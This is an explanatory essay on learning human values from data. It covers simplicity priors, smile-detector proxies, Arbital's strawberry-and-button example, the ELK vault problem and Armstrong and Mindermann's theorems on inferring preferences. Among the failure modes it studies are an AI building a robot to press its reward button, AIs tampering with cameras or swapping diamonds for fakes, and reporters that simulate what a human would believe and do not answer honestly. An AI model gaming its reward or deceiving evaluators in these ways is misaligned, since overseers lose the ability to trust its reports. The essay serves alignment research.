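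Finally, Arbital claims that value is fragile. If a full definition of value takes 1,000 bytes, an AI with 950 of them might achieve none of the value rather than 95% of it. The missing 50 bytes could be the part that requires somebody to be conscious and experience the good life. That example is persuasive, but it doesn't show that most omissions would be as bad.

Arbital also acknowledges that a very short program might pick out human values by simulating entire evolutionary histories until it found a species like ours. Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time, so human values might be simple by the strict definition. Arbital therefore restricts the thesis to methods that developers could use and would find acceptable. Premise 1 needs the same restriction, because a learner can't adopt a program it could never finish running.

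LessWrong Wiki's *Complexity of value* concludes directly from the high complexity of human values that a "random" AI is highly unlikely to have them. If "random" means drawn from the universal prior, this follows, because a goal of 50,000 bits has a starting weight of 2^(−50,000). But developers train AI systems rather than drawing them from a prior, so what matters is how much evidence it takes to overcome the starting odds.

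### How many examples it takes to draw level

On machine A in the earlier example, the smile detector is 48,000 bits shorter than "happy person", so the prior favours it by 2^48,000 to one. Examples on which the two rules disagree can overcome even these odds surprisingly quickly.

If neither rule allows for mistakes, one photograph is enough. A contented man with a straight face, labelled "happy", contradicts the smile detector and eliminates it. Real labels contain mistakes, however, so suppose that each rule gives a probability of 99% to the label it predicts and 1% to the other. When the rules disagree about a photograph and the label matches the intended concept, the weight of "happy person" is multiplied by 0.99 and that of the smile detector by 0.01. The odds move by a factor of 99 towards "happy person", and in bits this is

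log₂(0.99 / 0.01) = log₂(99) ≈ 6.63

The number of such photographs needed to draw level is therefore

48,000 / 6.63 ≈ 7,240

After that, three more photographs put "happy person" ahead by nearly a million to one. The learner needs slightly more photographs if some of the labels really are wrong. If 1% of them are, each photograph provides about 6.5 bits of evidence on average, and the learner needs about 7,390 photographs.

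Only photographs on which the two rules give different results count towards this total, so the rarer these photographs are, the larger the whole collection has to be.

| Share of photographs on which the rules disagree | Photographs needed to draw level |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 72,400 |
| 1 in 100 | 724,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 7,240,000 |
| None | No number is enough |

The engineers' collection belongs in the last row. If they added a hundred photographs of forced smiles and quiet contentment, the smile detector's lead would fall by 663 bits, to 47,337. A learner that followed Bayes's rule exactly would still be practically certain of the smile detector, and would treat the labels on the hundred photographs as errors.

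All these figures depend on an invented gap and a chosen error rate. If the rules allowed for errors in 10% of labels, each photograph would provide only 3.2 bits of evidence and the learner would need about 15,100 photographs. Whatever the figures, the number of examples needed grows in proportion to the gap in bits, even though the odds grow exponentially with it.

### A proxy with a list of exceptions

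A learner that must fit every label can still avoid the intended concept. It could use the smile detector and add a list of the training photographs on which the detector is wrong. To identify one photograph among a million takes about 20 bits, because 2^20 is slightly over a million. The patched rule therefore stays shorter than "happy person" until the list has

48,000 / 20 = 2,400

entries. If fewer than 2,400 of the million photographs are exceptions, which is about a quarter of one percent, the patched smile detector fits all the labels and is still the simpler rule. A more efficient code would ignore the order of the list and raise the limit to about 5,300.

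A learner that tolerates 1% errors does better to leave the exceptions as errors than to patch them this way, because each entry would add 20 bits to the program and improve the fit by only 6.63 bits. With or without the patch, the learner will get the next forced smile at a funeral wrong, since a list of old photographs has no effect on new ones.

More general patches do affect new cases. "Ignore smiles at funerals" takes more than 20 bits to express but may cover hundreds of photographs. Yudkowsky's essay on wishes uses an imaginary device, the Outcome Pump, to show how such patching can go wrong. The device makes whatever its user specifies more likely to happen. A user whose mother is trapped in a burning building asks for her to be as far as possible from its centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. If the user forbids explosions, she falls from a window and breaks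 her neck. Every patch excludes one disaster, and the wish becomes a giant table of the user's judgements. A human rescuer doesn't need the table, because they want the mother alive and can see which plans would kill her.

General patches also change the calculation, since they give the learner a series of better proxies to choose from. Suppose that one of these is 30,000 bits long and copes with funerals, actors and people who rarely smile. It is only 20,000 bits shorter than "happy person", so about 3,020 examples would offset its advantage. But they have to be examples that this proxy gets wrong, which are rarer and harder to think of. Whether its remaining errors matter depends on the fragility claim. The proxy might be good enough if value declines gradually as a definition gets worse, but it might be no better than the smile detector if a single omission can ruin everything.

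### Who finds the examples that matter

The obvious reply to the argument is for developers to collect more of the right data. This is mathematically correct, because enough examples on which the rules disagree will overcome any fixed gap in program length. It would also work for the engineers, who could hire actors to smile on demand, photograph people absorbed in books, and reach 7,240 examples in a few months. They could also include molecular smiley faces, because Yudkowsky has already described them.

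But somebody has to know which examples separate the rules. *Superexponential Conceptspace, and Simple Words*, an earlier post that *Magical Categories* builds on, illustrates how much this knowledge helps. A learner considers 325 possible rules for telling which days are good for tennis from features such as wind and temperature. If each example splits the remaining rules in half, nine examples are enough to find the right one, but an example on which all the remaining rules agree eliminates none of them.

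To choose examples that distinguish the intended rule from the wrong ones, people need some idea of what the wrong rules are. This is hard because, as in the burning building example, the user never thinks of an explosion, since no rescuer would consider one. Arbital describes a similar problem, in which the labelled data may leave 50 bytes of a 1,000-byte definition of value ambiguous. Fifty bytes are 400 bits, and at the error rate used above, about 60 examples would be enough to settle them, but those examples would have to bear on exactly the ambiguous bytes.

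Sometimes the people labelling the examples don't yet know how to classify a case themselves. Yudkowsky mentions Terri Schiavo, an American woman with severe brain damage whose family fought in court over whether to remove her feeding tube. A machine could not learn how to judge her case from photographs of living and dead people in ancient Greece. Nobody then could keep a person alive in that condition, so the considerations that matter in her case would not have affected how anyone labelled the photographs.

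A learner could do some of this work itself, by finding cases on which its leading hypotheses disagree and asking people about them. That would help it distinguish smiles from happiness if both rules were among those hypotheses. But a practical learner can track only a few hypotheses, and one that ranked rules by length on machine A would be unlikely to keep "happy person" among them. Even a complete set of answers would not rule out another proxy, the labeller model, which predicts what the person answering will say and so agrees with every label by design.

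## Proxies that predict the person who gives the labels

More labels can't easily rule out a labeller model, because every label comes from the person the model predicts. In the photographs example, the labeller model is the rule "the engineers will label this picture 'happy'". This rule differs from the intended concept only where the engineers make a mistake, and in those cases their label supports the labeller model.

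### From the strawberry to the button

Arbital's *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger* illustrates the problem using a much simpler concept than happiness. Some developers want an AI to put a strawberry on a pedestal in front of its webcam. To teach it what a strawberry is, one person places various objects on the pedestal while a second person watches and presses a button whenever there seems to be a strawberry there. After training, the AI can make or fetch objects itself.

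Each button press is the last step in a chain of causes. A farm grows a strawberry, someone carries it to the pedestal, and the viewer sees it, believes it is a strawberry and presses the button. The developers want the AI to learn the concept of the fruit, but in ordinary training the labels fit other steps in the chain just as well. The AI might learn "things that come from strawberry farms", "things that make the viewer think of a strawberry" or "anything that gets the button pressed". A realistic plastic strawberry would satisfy its goal if it had learned the viewer's belief, and an AI that had learned the button press could build a small robot to press the button.

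Concepts later in the causal chain fit the labels at least as well as the fruit does, because the fruit affects the label only through them. A rule about button presses covers every case in which a strawberry leads the viewer to press, and it can also cover later errors that a rule about strawberries can't. In Arbital's example, the viewer slips on a banana peel and hits the button while a scarf is on the pedestal. Neither strawberries nor the viewer's beliefs explain that label, but a rule about the button can take into account a peel on the control room floor.

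Adding a supervisor who can override the viewer only adds one person to the chain. Letting the AI experiment may make things worse. If it presses the button itself while the pedestal is empty, it gets a positive label, which is evidence that only the button matters.

Arbital concludes that the most accurate predictive model will always be "whatever makes the positive-instance button be pressed", provided the AI understands enough of the causal chain leading to the button press. But a learner with a simplicity prior weighs accuracy against length, and a rule that covers the viewer's eyesight, beliefs and footing may be much longer than a rule about a red fruit.

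### What wrong labels cost the intended concept

The two-part code puts length and fit on the same scale. Suppose the engineers label 10,000 photographs and get 2% of them wrong, always in ways that someone who knew them well could predict. Perhaps they mistake good actors for happy people. "Happy person" then gets 200 labels wrong, and the code has to record which ones. With an efficient code, each wrong label takes log₂(1/0.02) ≈ 5.644 bits and each correct one log₂(1/0.98) ≈ 0.02915 bits, so the labels need

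200 × 5.644 + 9,800 × 0.02915 ≈ 1,414 bits

If 2% of 10,000 labels are wrong, the program for "happy person" needs about 1,414 bits of corrections, which is 10,000 times the entropy of a 2% event (about 0.1414 bits). A perfect model of the labeller predicts the mistakes too, so it needs no corrections. It therefore gives the shorter total for program and corrections if its program is less than about 1,414 bits longer than the one for "happy person".

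An allowance of 1,414 bits is about 177 characters of plain text, too few for anyone to describe an engineer's psychology from scratch. But the allowance grows with every label, while the difference in program length stays the same. Suppose that on machine A the labeller model takes 80,000 bits, 30,000 more than "happy person". The two are tied after about 212,000 labels, and the labeller model is well ahead after a million.

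The smile detector is also still a candidate. Suppose it disagrees with "happy person" on one photograph in 100, and both rules allow for 2% of labels being wrong. The total for each rule is the length of its program plus the length of its corrections.

| Rule | Program on machine A | Total after 200,000 photographs | Total after 1,000,000 photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smile detector | 2,000 bits | 41,100 bits | 197,300 bits |
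| "Happy person" | 50,000 bits | 78,300 bits | 191,400 bits |
| Labeller model | 80,000 bits | 80,000 bits | 80,000 bits |

With these invented figures, the intended concept, "happy person", never has the lowest total. The smile detector has the lowest total until about 400,000 photographs, after which the labeller model does. "Happy person" would not have a lower total than the smile detector until about 890,000. If the photographs were chosen so that the smile detector was wrong about half of them, "happy person" would have the lowest total from about 18,000 photographs to about 212,000.

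A shorter program may also predict the labeller's mistakes without modelling the labeller. If all the wrong labels in the strawberry example came from plastic fakes, the rule "strawberries and convincing copies" would predict them. An AI with that rule might deliver plastic fruit, but would have no reason to build a robot to press the button.

However, the labeller model may need far fewer bits than the example assumes. A machine that already had a good model of people could reuse it both to predict its labellers and to describe "happy person". Both descriptions would then be short, and 1,414 bits may be enough to decide between them.

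### The diamond in the vault

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, describe a case in which a learner might acquire a labeller model even if nobody makes a mistake. An AI operates a vault that protects a diamond, and the owner watches through a camera. One part of the AI, the predictor, forecasts what the camera will show after any sequence of actions. The AI then carries out a sequence whose forecast looks good to people. Some sequences replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and their forecasts look good too.

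To forecast the video correctly, the predictor must have represented the tampering. The developers therefore add a reporter, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They train the reporter on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer, and hope that it will also answer harder questions honestly.

Two different reporters would get every training question right. One is the direct translator, which finds the predictor's own information about the diamond and puts it into human terms. If the predictor keeps track of what is at each point in space, the translator searches those points for the diamond and reports whether it is in the vault, in a robber's pack or out of the country. The other is the human simulator, a labeller model that takes only the actions and the video from the predictor and works out what a person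 who saw them would believe. If a theft leaves the video looking normal and the question is whether the diamond is still in the vault, the translator answers "no" and the simulator answers "yes".

Any mistake in the human answers would favour the simulator, but Christiano and colleagues mostly set mistakes aside. Without mistakes, the two reporters fit the data equally well, and which one the learner acquires depends on its inductive bias.

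Better data would rule out some reporters that simulate a human viewer. For example, a trusted person could tamper with the camera in a way that fools other people, then label the case using their knowledge of what they did. A reporter that simulates an ordinary viewer would get this case wrong, but one that simulates an extremely careful viewer, who checks for every trick a person could think of, would get it right. That second reporter would still miss a theft that relied on physics no human understands, and people can't label examples of such thefts.

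### Penalties on the human simulator

Since data may not separate the two reporters, Christiano and colleagues look for a penalty that would make training favour the translator. They test each idea by trying to imagine a case, even an unlikely one, in which it fails, because they want a method that works no matter how the predictor represents the world.

A penalty on program length may favour the simulator over the translator if the predictor represents the world very differently from the way we do. The simulator has to contain a whole model of how a person thinks, which has a fixed size. The translator needs only a definition of each human concept in the predictor's terms, but these definitions may get longer as the predictor's way of representing the world gets further from ours. If the predictor works with atoms, or with the fields that underlie them, a program that counts the people in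 a room has to build up several layers of concepts before it reaches "person".

Christiano and colleagues give an example of this in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to three simple rules. In their example, the predictor tracks every cell, while the people see only the total number of live cells in large blocks and think in terms of objects that stay still, flicker or travel. The simulator has to include the people's rules for how these objects behave, and the translator has to include the exact pattern of cells that makes up each object. As the objects get larger, the patterns grow in proportion to the number of cells and the rules grow more slowly, so the translator can be longer than the simulator. This is a worst case, because a short program can produce a large pattern if the pattern is regular.

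Another option is to penalise computing time. The simulator has to work through its model of a person for every question, whereas the translator can look up what the predictor has already worked out. But if the predictor has ten trillion variables, looking things up may be slow too, and the simulator's work doesn't grow with the predictor. Christiano and colleagues were more hopeful about penalising time than length, because hard enough training questions might give the translator a lasting advantage. *Musings on the Speed Prior* is more sceptical. A strong enough penalty on time favours a table of memorised answers, which is very fast but useless for new questions. Developers therefore have to penalise length as well, and this may favour the simulator again if the translator is much longer.

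A third proposal uses the order in which the predictor computes things. The simulator depends on the video, which comes last, whereas the translator can stop as soon as the predictor has established that the diamond is gone. Developers could therefore penalise a reporter for relying on downstream variables, meaning those computed later. The counterexample is a robber who first rigs the camera to show a safe diamond whatever happens, and only later decides whether to steal it. What the owner will believe is then settled before whether the diamond will be stolen. A reporter that stops as soon as it can establish either one would answer "yes" too early, and the penalty would favour this shortcut if it ever saved time in training.

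### What later work has added

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center, which devised the vault example, offered prizes for better ideas and received 197 proposals. Its *ELK prize results* groups most of them into families and gives counterexamples.

One proposal was to penalise sudden changes in the reporter's answers. In a series of thefts, for example, the robber might put a screen in front of the camera faster each time, until it goes up between two frames and the viewer can't see it happen. The simulator's answer then flips from "stolen" to "safe", although the theft has barely changed. But it is hard to measure how much has changed. If the predictor stores its information as sentences, inserting the word "not" barely alters the text but greatly alters the world it describes, so an honest translator would also change its answers suddenly.

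Another idea was to start with a simple predictor, for which translation is easy, and then train a series of reporters as the predictor improves. Each reporter would need only a small update, so the reporters might stay honest. This could fail if the predictor acquires an entirely new way of representing the world, because the translator would then need a large addition at once and a simulator might be shorter.

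Many of these counterexamples assume that the simulator is much shorter and faster than the translator. They show that none of the proposals is guaranteed to work, but the proposals might still work on real systems. For practical use, Christiano and colleagues suggest training many reporters with different penalties and treating an action as dangerous if any of them reports tampering.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) turns the informal argument into theorems. One of them covers training strategies that do not favour one equally capable system over another. Such a strategy may produce a system that simulates the evaluator instead of one that honestly reports its beliefs, even if the evaluator makes no mistakes in training. The theorem would not apply to a method biased towards honest reporting, and the penalties were meant to provide such a bias.

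Some evidence also suggests that the knowledge a translator needs is available inside real systems. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) found that probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal state, could recover correct information even in contexts where the model had learned to give wrong answers.

Some entrants for the prizes suggested training on judgements from a series of increasingly careful evaluators, hoping that the system would extrapolate to the truth. The Alignment Research Center objected that the system might learn to simulate a slightly better evaluator who could still be fooled. Telling the system which evaluator produced each judgement would not solve this, because it might behave badly when asked about an evaluator it had never seen.

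Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, tested a similar idea on small language models. In one experiment, a model judged whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was correct. Accepting a wrong answer earned between 0.5 and 1.5 times as much reward as rejecting it, and each prompt described how suggestible the evaluator was. After training, the researchers gave the model prompts describing an evaluator who wasn't suggestible at all, which it had never encountered. It accepted an average of 21.6% of wrong answers, compared with 47.9% for models trained without the descriptions. Three of the nine runs did not show this improvement.

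This is encouraging, but the test was fairly easy. Over half the range of suggestibility used in training, rejecting a wrong answer already earned more than accepting it, so the model had plenty of practice at the behaviour the researchers wanted. The researchers had also designed each evaluator's flaw, so they knew exactly what it was. Developers who don't know where their labels go wrong would have trouble writing the descriptions. In a second experiment, on political even-handedness, Harris and colleagues trained models on slanted articles. Even-handedness fell from 82% before training to 49.8% without descriptions of the slant and 64.8% with them, so the descriptions prevented slightly less than half the decline.

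### Keeping the labeller out of the concept

One reply is that the labeller model gains only from mistakes it can predict. If the engineers' wrong labels are random slips, both rules need the same 1,414 bits of corrections and the shorter program wins. If half the mistakes are random, the labeller model still needs about 808 bits of corrections, so it wins only if it is less than about 606 bits longer than the intended concept. The labeller model also gains less when predictable mistakes are rare. If it is 30,000 bits longer than the intended concept, it needs about 212,000 labels to make up the difference when one label in 50 is a predictable mistake, but about 20 million when one in 10,000 is.

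Christiano and colleagues think that developers could get error rates very low. If 10,000 examples are enough to train an honest reporter, an error rate well below one in 10,000 will probably leave no mistakes among them. Developers could also train a second AI to point out how an answer might be wrong, and recheck or discard the few examples that do most to push the reporter towards simulating the human. This is a strong reply if the intended concept is the shorter program, but even perfect labels don't help if the model of the labeller is shorter, as the human simulator may be.

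Labels have predictable features other than mistakes, such as the person's choice of words. *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* points out that a question usually has many correct answers in different words, and that a system that has to match the person's exact wording needs a fairly good understanding of how that person thinks. It proposes penalising an answer only when it is unambiguously worse than another. An honest answer in unusual words is then not penalised, and the labeller model loses the part of its advantage that came from predicting the wording.

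Arbital suggests building the separation into the learner. If the AI has a causal model with distinct parts for the strawberry and the viewer, a training rule could force everything it learns about the viewer into the viewer's part. Another rule could stop the strawberry concept from growing more complicated once the AI has learned it well enough. Arbital warns that the strawberry concept could still come to include the viewer's psychology indirectly, because the AI might learn some very complicated property of the object's surface that happens to hold exactly when the object would fool the viewer. A cap on complexity would make this harder, but developers would have to set the cap before they knew how complicated the intended concept needs to be.

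Developers could also have the AI stay close to its training examples. If every strawberry in training came from a supermarket, the AI would buy the same brand from the same shop and have no reason to make a plastic one. This is safer, but much of the reason for having a capable AI is to find methods that people haven't thought of, and this restriction would largely prevent that.

Finally, the AI could ask whether people meant strawberries or things that look like strawberries to the viewer. Anyone could answer that, and a single reply would tell the AI more about which concept they meant than thousands of further button presses. The AI has to ask in words or detailed descriptions, because a real test with a plastic strawberry would fool the viewer again. It also has to treat the reply as an instruction about which concept to use. If it treats the reply as one more label to predict, a labeller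 model will predict that people say "strawberries" and otherwise stay the same.

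## Why simplicity does not separate a person's wants from their mistakes

A system could also infer what people want from their actions, without labels, which is called inverse reinforcement learning. But people forget things, misjudge odds and fall back on habits, so the system has to decide which actions show what they want and which are mistakes. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017, presented at NeurIPS 2018) asked whether a preference for simple explanations could make that decision. Their answer combines theorems with a conjecture, and most of the later disagreement is about the conjecture.

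### Policies, rewards and planners

A policy, π, specifies what a person would do in every possible situation. A reward function, R, describes what the person wants, by giving each action in each situation a number between −1 and 1. A planner, p, is a rule that turns any reward function into a policy, and it contains all of the person's skill and all of their biases. A planner and a reward function are compatible with the person's behaviour if

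p(R) = π

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the whole policy. No real observer does, but the assumption strengthens their result, because it means more observation can't solve the problem.

Suppose Nadia buys a drink from a machine every morning. She chooses tea when she is rested, but when she is tired she presses the top button, which is sometimes tea and sometimes coffee. She gets coffee in only one of the four possible situations, when she is tired and coffee is at the top. Most people would say that Nadia wants tea and that the coffee is a mistake. But at least five pairs of planner and reward function fit what she does.

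| Pair | What Nadia wants | How she chooses | What a helper would bring her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable | Tea | Picks what she wants when rested, the top button when tired | Always tea |
| Fully rational | Coffee when she is tired and it is at the top, otherwise tea | Always picks what she wants | Whatever she would have picked |
| Fully anti-rational | Tea when she is tired and coffee is at the top, otherwise coffee | Always picks what she doesn't want | The opposite of what she would have picked |
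| Indifferent | Nothing in particular | Follows a fixed list of habits | Anything |
| Reasonable, with the signs reversed | Coffee | Picks what she doesn't want when rested, the top button when tired | Always coffee |

All five pairs predict every cup correctly. Armstrong and Mindermann call the fully rational, fully anti-rational and indifferent pairs degenerate. Each puts all of Nadia's behaviour into either the planner or the reward function and leaves almost nothing in the other. The fully rational pair, for instance, gives a reward of 1 to whatever she does and 0 to everything else, and its planner picks the action with the highest reward. They call a pair "reasonable" if it agrees with human judgements about when people are being rational.

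### What the theorems prove

According to the paper's no-free-lunch theorem, for any policy and any reward function, some planner makes the two compatible. The proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces that policy. A person's behaviour therefore doesn't rule out any reward function unless the observer assumes something about the planner.

This ignorance can be costly for a helper. The regret of a policy is the amount of reward it misses:

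regret(π, R) = value of the best policy under R − value of π under R

Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show that whatever the helper does, there is a reward function under which its regret is at least half of the largest regret possible. In Nadia's case, a helper could limit its expected regret to that half by tossing a coin for every cup, but no helper could guarantee anything better.

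This is not very surprising, because the observer has assumed nothing. The usual way around a no-free-lunch theorem is to assume that simpler explanations are more likely. So Armstrong and Mindermann tried this next, measuring the simplicity of a pair by its Kolmogorov complexity.

Take the shortest pair that is compatible with the policy. A short program can run its planner on its reward function to get the policy, and another short program can turn the policy into any of the degenerate pairs. To get the indifferent pair, for example, it makes a planner that always outputs the policy and adds a reward of zero everywhere. Let c be the most that any such conversion, or a reversal of both signs, can add to the length of any pair. Then

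K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(shortest compatible pair) + c

These conversions take only a few lines in an ordinary programming language, so c should be small. All three degenerate pairs are therefore within a small constant of the lowest possible complexity.

The same argument covers the last row of the table. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward function leaves the behaviour unchanged, and reversing them again restores the original pair, so the complexities of the two pairs differ by at most c. A simplicity prior therefore gives almost no reason to prefer "Nadia wants tea" to "Nadia wants coffee and is bad at getting it".

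The paper's appendix gives an example in which two opposite wants are both plausible. Alice is playing poker and holds a hand that loses only if Bob has two particular cards. Bob has been playing very confidently, and Alice stays in. She may want the money and think Bob probably doesn't have those cards. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he does have them. For this hand, the two reward functions are exact opposites.

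Penalising running time as well as length doesn't remove the problem. The indifferent pair runs about as fast as the policy itself, and the other two degenerate pairs can run nearly as fast if the planner can read the reward function's code. Penalising only the planner or only the reward function doesn't help either, because each degenerate pair has one half that is almost empty. But Rohin Shah, introducing Armstrong's *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, cautions that the proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity. He considers it suggestive for the other techniques that machine-learning engineers use to keep models simple, but says it doesn't clearly extend to all of them.

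### Close to the minimum is not the minimum

The theorem shows that the degenerate pairs are close to the simplest, but not that they are simpler than the reasonable pair. Under the universal prior, even a small constant makes a large difference to the odds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the reasonable pair takes 100 bits, that running its planner on its reward function takes 10 more, and that turning a policy into a degenerate pair takes 20. A degenerate pair derived from the reasonable pair then takes 130 bits. A degenerate pair is simpler than the reasonable one only if the behaviour has a program shorter than 80 bits that doesn't use the reasonable pair.

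| | No shorter program for the behaviour | A 60-bit program for the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable pair | 100 bits | 100 bits |
| Policy | 110 bits | 60 bits |
| Each degenerate pair | 130 bits | 80 bits |
| Prior odds | About a billion to one for the reasonable pair | About a million to one for each degenerate pair |

Both columns satisfy the theorem with c = 30. In the left-hand column, a learner with a simplicity prior would conclude that Nadia wants tea rather than any of the degenerate alternatives. To show that simplicity misleads the learner, Armstrong and Mindermann also need the claim that real people fit the right-hand column. They present this as a conjecture and support it with arguments they describe as mostly qualitative.

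Their main argument is that a reasonable pair has to encode every human bias. In a well-known experiment on one such bias, anchoring, people who had just thought about the last digits of their social security number offered more for goods if the digits were high. A reasonable pair has to specify how strong this effect is, why it is stronger for chocolate than for wine, and which people are most prone to it. An observer could then use the pair to calculate how far a person falls short of their own wants in every situation. The degenerate pairs make this calculation trivial, as with the fully rational pair, which implies that nobody ever falls short.

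They add that people disagree about what counts as irrational. Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and people sometimes change their minds about which answer to a decision theory puzzle is rational after hearing an argument about it. A particular reasonable pair would therefore contain information about whoever drew the line between wants and mistakes, as well as about the person being judged. Philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to draw this line and haven't found one.

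### Does more information mean a longer program?

*Preferences and biases, the information argument* later restated the case as the claim that biases and preferences together contain more information than behaviour does. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who writes about AI forecasting, objected that this doesn't establish the conjecture. The laws of physics and the initial state of the universe contain more information than a complete list of events, because they also determine what would have happened if things had gone differently. Yet they may be the shortest way to generate the list, in which case they are no more complex than it is.

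Armstrong replied with a comparison to compressed files. If one file unpacks into a picture, and another unpacks into the same picture plus an extra, complicated one, the second file has to be larger, provided that the extra picture is at least partly independent of the first. The shared picture stands for the person's behaviour, and the extra one stands for the full account of their biases.

The proviso is the important part, and conditional complexity makes it exact. Since any compatible pair generates the policy, a standard identity gives, up to a constant,

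K(p, R) = K(π) + K(p, R given π\*)

where π\* is the shortest program for the policy. The last term is the number of extra bits it takes to find the pair once the behaviour has been compressed as far as possible. If the shortest program for Nadia's behaviour already contains her wants and her planner as separate parts, a few bits are enough to say where to cut. If it mixes them together, the last term could be very large. "Encodes more information" implies "has higher complexity" only in the second case.

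Not all of Armstrong and Mindermann's arguments bear on this term. Human biases are intricate, which makes K(p, R) large, but they also affect behaviour, so K(π) is large too. Disagreements between judges are better evidence, because if reasonable people disagree on a thousand separate yes-or-no questions about what counts as a mistake, it takes up to a thousand bits to specify one set of answers. One set might still take few bits to specify if it happened to match how the brain produces behaviour. The long search for a simple method is weak evidence either way, because people can fail to find a short program that exists. Armstrong conceded to Kokotajlo that a simple method might exist, but thought that anyone relying on one would have to support the claim.

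The answer also depends on the description language. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that their informal claim is plainly false in a language built to give the reasonable pair a one-character code. They exclude such languages by calling a language reasonable only if c is "intuitively low enough".

Machine B, with its library of human concepts, would pass their test. Reversing a sign is as easy on B as on A, so the theorem holds on both. The conjecture could be true on A and false on B if the library includes theory of mind, the human ability to work out what other people think and want. Armstrong made much the same point to Kokotajlo, saying that separating someone's preferences from their mistakes is simple with theory of mind and complex without it. The invariance theorem doesn't determine which case applies to a given learner, because the constant may be as large as the library.

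### Kokotajlo's comparison with physics

Kokotajlo's broader objection was that the argument proves too much. Physicists explain events by combining laws with initial conditions, much as Armstrong and Mindermann explain behaviour by combining a planner with a reward function. Physics has degenerate pairs too. In one, the "law" lists everything that ever happens, whatever the initial conditions. In another, the initial conditions contain the whole history and the law just outputs it. Both are only slightly longer than the shortest description of events. If the existence of such pairs were enough to show that Occam's razor fails, it would fail in physics too, where many people expect it to find the true laws given enough data and computing power.

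Armstrong answered that the two tasks are different. Physicists want to predict what happens, which corresponds to finding a person's policy, and simplicity helps with that. A physicist with unlimited data and reasoning power would have nothing left to do, but an observer who could predict everything Nadia does would still have to decide whether the coffee was a mistake. *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* similarly distinguishes treating people as having preferences in order to predict them from doing so in order to satisfy those preferences.

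Kokotajlo was not persuaded, because physicists also want to know what would have happened in other circumstances, and for that they need to separate laws from initial conditions even if they already know every event. This is a good reply to the claim that physics needs only prediction, but it doesn't show that human behaviour divides as cleanly. Another participant in the discussion accepted that the argument also applies to physics, but expected a simple law to give the right answers about other circumstances only if the universe really follows that law. This participant would have been astonished if people had a reward function in their heads that drove what they did.

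The comparison works least well for the pair with reversed signs. Kokotajlo argued that any theory has a twin with two changes that cancel out, and that nobody worries about these twins elsewhere. Physicists could call the electron's charge positive and the proton's negative, rewrite the equations to match, and lose nothing. In Nadia's case, the twin theory also makes the same predictions, but a helper that believed it would bring her coffee every morning. The reversal causes a serious error here because the helper acts on only one half of the explanation.

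They didn't agree, but both accept that the theorem about degenerate pairs has much stronger support than the conjecture. Kokotajlo also suspects Armstrong and Mindermann's conclusion is right, and objects only to the argument for it. He expects a good theory of the mind to have many components, so people will have to debate which ones an AI should serve and which it should improve on.

Kokotajlo also gives an example where simplicity seems to help. Someone claims to care about the poor but gives little, gives publicly and chooses ineffective charities. You could explain each fact with a separate excuse, or conclude that the person mainly wants to be seen to care. Many people would choose the second explanation because it is simpler. But they would be choosing between two fairly sensible accounts, having already left out the possibility that the person wants the poor to suffer and is very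 bad at making that happen.

### What a normative assumption adds

Choosing between pairs with identical behaviour requires what Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption, which is an assumption about wants or rationality. Because the behaviour is identical, observing it cannot supply this assumption. They argue that people must share many such assumptions, because the theorem applies to human observers too, yet people often agree about what somebody wants.

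One example is that people's regrets are accurate. Suppose that whenever Nadia gets coffee, she says, "I should have had tea." The remark is itself behaviour, and under the fully rational pair she makes it because she enjoys complaining. If the observer assumes that she means it, she must have wanted tea that morning, which rules out the fully rational pair, the indifferent pair and the pair with reversed signs. The fully anti-rational pair remains, because the coffee was a mistake under that pair too. To rule it out, the observer must also assume that Nadia would have complained about the tea if she hadn't wanted it.

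Other assumptions concern what ought to be irrelevant. *Normative assumptions* compares three versions of the anchoring experiment. In the first, people offer more for a product after hearing a high random number. In the second, they offer more to a seller who compliments them than to one who insults them. In the third, the compliments and insults are also broadcast to the world. The change in behaviour could be the same each time, but the paper would class the first as a bias, the third as perfectly rational and the second as somewhere in between. The judgements differ because we think being insulted in public matters to people and hearing a random number doesn't.

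Even textbook proofs of irrationality rely on such assumptions. Economists often show that a person's preferences are irrational by describing a series of trades that the person would accept one at a time, becoming steadily poorer. A reader of the same post pointed out that the person might enjoy making the trades, as other people enjoy things they buy repeatedly. To call the losses a mistake, we have to assume that people don't value such trades for their own sake.

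How many assumptions a learner needs is still in dispute. One critic of Armstrong's post recalled picking up a knife that morning and making a sandwich instead of stabbing himself. The anti-rational pair implies that he wanted to stab himself, so he argued that a few obvious examples like this should rule out a great many bad reward functions. Armstrong agreed that any particular bad reward function is easy to reject, but expected many others to fit the new constraints and still be simpler than the reasonable one. He thought that by the time the developers had excluded them all, they would have more or less written the right answer by hand. Neither of them produced a set of constraints and tested it.

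Another commenter suggested requiring that the reward function be simple and that the person be much better than chance at achieving it. This works for Nadia. Of the 16 possible policies for her four situations, five get tea at least three times, as hers does, so her success is worth log₂(16/5) ≈ 1.7 bits. Only one policy satisfies the fully rational reward function every time, so success at that is worth 4 bits. Describing the exception about tired mornings probably takes more than the extra 2.3 bits, so "Nadia wants tea" wins. However, the requirement assumes that people are fairly good at getting what they want, which is itself a normative assumption. The commenter also noticed that the requirement tends to favour simple intermediate goals. For example, the goal inferred for a man who works long hours to support his family might be money.

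Looking inside the person's head could reduce the number of assumptions. Alice's motives would be clear if we could see that she estimates her chances from the cards and stays in only when she expects to win. But we would first have to know which part of her brain does the estimating. In a 2020 talk, Armstrong described an agent whose design is completely known, with one component for knowledge and another for preferences. If someone erases the labels, an observer can put them back the wrong way round and the diagram still fits. He thought that knowing more about how preferences behave would narrow the options, but that some human supervision would always be necessary.

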